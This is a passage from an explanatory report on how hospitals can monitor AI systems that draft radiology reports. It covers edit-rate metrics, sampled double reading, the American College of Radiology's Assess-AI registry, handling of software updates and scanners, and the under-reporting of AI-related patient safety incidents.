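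Many edits have nothing to do with accuracy. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), GPT compared trainees' breast imaging reports with the senior radiologists' versions, and readers judged some of the differences it flagged to be stylistic or clinically irrelevant. The word error rate also counts such edits, but it is still a useful warning because a sudden jump after an update suggests that something has changed.

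*RADAR* offers a more informative method. GPT-4o listed the differences between preliminary and final reports, then a radiologist removed errors from the list, added any differences it had missed and graded the results. A hospital could do this each month for a sample of its drafts. The researchers excluded edits about earlier scans because they had only one CT scan per patient. A hospital has the earlier scans and should include those edits, since some would be corrections to comparisons between scans.

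The share of drafts accepted without edits is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Suppose radiologists used to correct fabrications in 40 of every 1,000 drafts and now correct them in 20:

| | Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Corrected | Signed with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Later, if the drafts improved | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Later, if the radiologists became less careful | 50 | 20 | 30 |

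The edit log would look the same in both later cases, although one has six times as many faulty signed reports as the other.

NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which summarises hospital notes, has a dashboard that tracks "edit depth", the number of changes a user makes before accepting a summary. In the MHRA's collection of case studies, NHS England explains that a fall in edit depth could mean tired users or better summaries, and that further studies are needed before it can interpret one. A rise could mean that the software has got worse, and the dashboard did detect a change to the model that led to more editing. The MHRA also expects users to check less carefully as they come to trust a product, and suggests looking at review time alongside edits.

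A count of edits to a record, even substantial ones, would not show which were helpful and which were harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 patient records from clinics in Kenya, where a language model advised clinicians on their notes. Reviewers found harmful advice in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. In 118 cases, the final record no longer contained a risk that was in the clinician's first notes.

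Corrections to signed reports are better evidence of real mistakes, because someone thought the error was worth fixing. But they often come late and, as at Northwestern, are rare. An invented finding that leads to an unnecessary scan may never prompt a correction, since the referring doctor may simply be relieved that the scan was normal.

Only sampled double reading looks directly for errors that everyone has missed. A second radiologist reads the scan without seeing the draft or the signed report, notes the findings, and compares them with the signed report. If the department did this for 2% of its 400 daily reports, it would need nearly eight working weeks to check 300. Double reading is therefore too slow to catch a sudden failure, but it can show whether a falling edit rate means that the drafts are improving or that radiologists are missing more errors.

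Results should be plotted by week and by type of patient as well as averaged over the year. A program for examining tissue slides, discussed at one MHRA workshop, had a sensitivity of about 91%, above its 90% target, but its sensitivity varied noticeably from week to week.

### The College's registry

In the United States, hospitals can send monitoring data to Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology. According to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a hospital submits the AI results and the radiology reports with patients' identities removed. A language model then answers a question about each report, such as whether the radiologist described bleeding inside the skull, and the registry compares the answer with the AI result. The hospital can see how often the two agree and how its rate compares with that of similar hospitals. The registry also records the imaging equipment,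 scanning protocol and software version, which can help staff trace a sudden change to its cause.

Assess-AI was built for detection programs. The American College of Radiology lists 12 uses, including pneumothorax, pleural effusion and misplaced tubes, but not drafted reports. *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics*, from the American College of Radiology, describes work on monitoring report-drafting models as still in research and development.

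Extending the registry to drafts will require an independent comparison as well as new findings on the list. The College calls the findings extracted from reports "surrogate ground truth", partly because the language model can misread a report. If a report also began as an AI draft, an invented effusion that the radiologist failed to delete would appear in both the AI output and the signed report, and the registry would count it as agreement. A hospital could keep the comparison independent by having radiologists report a small random share of scans without drafts.

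Huang and colleagues report that Northwestern's system logs all its activity to a monitoring database. However, no hospital, including Northwestern, appears to have published routine monitoring results for reports drafted by such systems.

### New models and new scanners

An acceptance test applies only to the version and equipment that the department tested, and software updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received a new software version.

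NHS England tested such a change in the Airlock by replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Safe Summarisation. It used synthetic patient notes and had a language model score the summaries. According to MHRA's collection, the summaries became more complete and concise but less readable, apparently because the newer model packed more information into them. Adding three sentences to the prompt, telling the model to write as a senior consultant, also changed the completeness scores. But those scores varied widely when the team ran the same notes through the system 500 times, and nobody had yet calibrated the scoring model against human judgements. A hospital should therefore have radiologists judge at least some of the reports in any retest.

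Automatic scores can also miss changes in the patients. The NHS England team introduced an unfamiliar disease halfway through a four-week series of notes, and the scores did not reveal it. The surrounding text contained enough information for the summarising model to produce a plausible summary, and the scoring model also lacked information about the disease. Completeness fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes. The team concluded that monitoring the input for anything unexpected and getting quick feedback from users would work better.

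Images from a new scanner could be an unexpected input for a radiology department's drafting system. The MHRA notes that scanner type, resolution and image processing can affect what AI detects on tissue slides, and X-ray machines differ in similar ways. The department should test the system on images from the new machine before radiologists rely on its drafts. For a software update, it can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans and check every abnormality or comparison that appears only in the new version's drafts. It should also add recent scans to the test set each time and not share the set with the vendor, who could tune the software to it.

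Regulators can handle planned updates through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make, how it will test them and what results would block them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new review each time. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to Alshahrani and Behzad. NHS England's trial plan covered changes to the model, prompts, reference material and monitoring, and blocked any update that failed its checks.

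Draft British regulations published in 2026 include such plans, but only for products that an independent body has to assess. This would exclude Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, and therefore Safe Summarisation, the tool that tested the idea, which NHS England intends to certify as Class I. The third phase of the Airlock, funded until 2029, is meant to turn such findings into clearer guidance, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026).

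These plans make sense, because a long review could delay a fix for a dangerous error. But they mean that a hospital could receive a substantially different model without a new authorisation to alert its staff. The contract should require the vendor to announce every update, including changes to prompts, and to let the hospital test it in shadow mode first. The hospital should also be able to return to the previous version.

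### Incident reports

A search of 2026 news coverage found no case of patient harm traced to generated text in an imaging report. The search did not cover individual records in MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices, or in the public databases of AI incidents, so a case may exist there.

Official reports on any kind of AI are scarce. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, examined a limited sample of incidents that Pennsylvania's healthcare facilities had reported to the state. In most, AI had helped detect or prevent a problem, for example by finding something a person had missed on a scan. Very few described AI as a cause. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, 16% of which described actual harm. It warns, however, that such reports give no reliable estimate of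 how often harm occurs.

Under-reporting is likely for several reasons. TechTarget cites data from the US Office of Inspector General showing that about half of all patient safety events go unreported. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects the Pennsylvania reports, points out that staff may not know AI was involved, may not mention it, or may discover a wrong recommendation only much later. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well MAUDE captures problems particular to AI. Text-only software that the law does not treat as a medical device may never appear in MAUDE.

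Errors in radiology reports drafted by a language model are especially hard to trace to the software. Once a radiologist signs a report that contains an invented fracture, the error looks like the radiologist's own, and the referring doctor has no reason to suspect the model.

Surveys suggest that AI errors in healthcare are more common than official reports indicate. In August 2026, the patient safety organisation ECRI said that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often these reach patients. It had surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for safety or quality. Over the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, and another 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and covered all kinds of AI, so it provides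 little evidence about radiology.

ECRI now accepts reports of AI errors through its own network, including errors that staff caught in time. The Patient Safety Authority asks hospitals to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the error report and name the product. For an error in an AI-drafted imaging report, a hospital can do this only if it has kept the original draft and the software version, because the signed imaging report alone will not show whether a person or the software wrote the false sentence.
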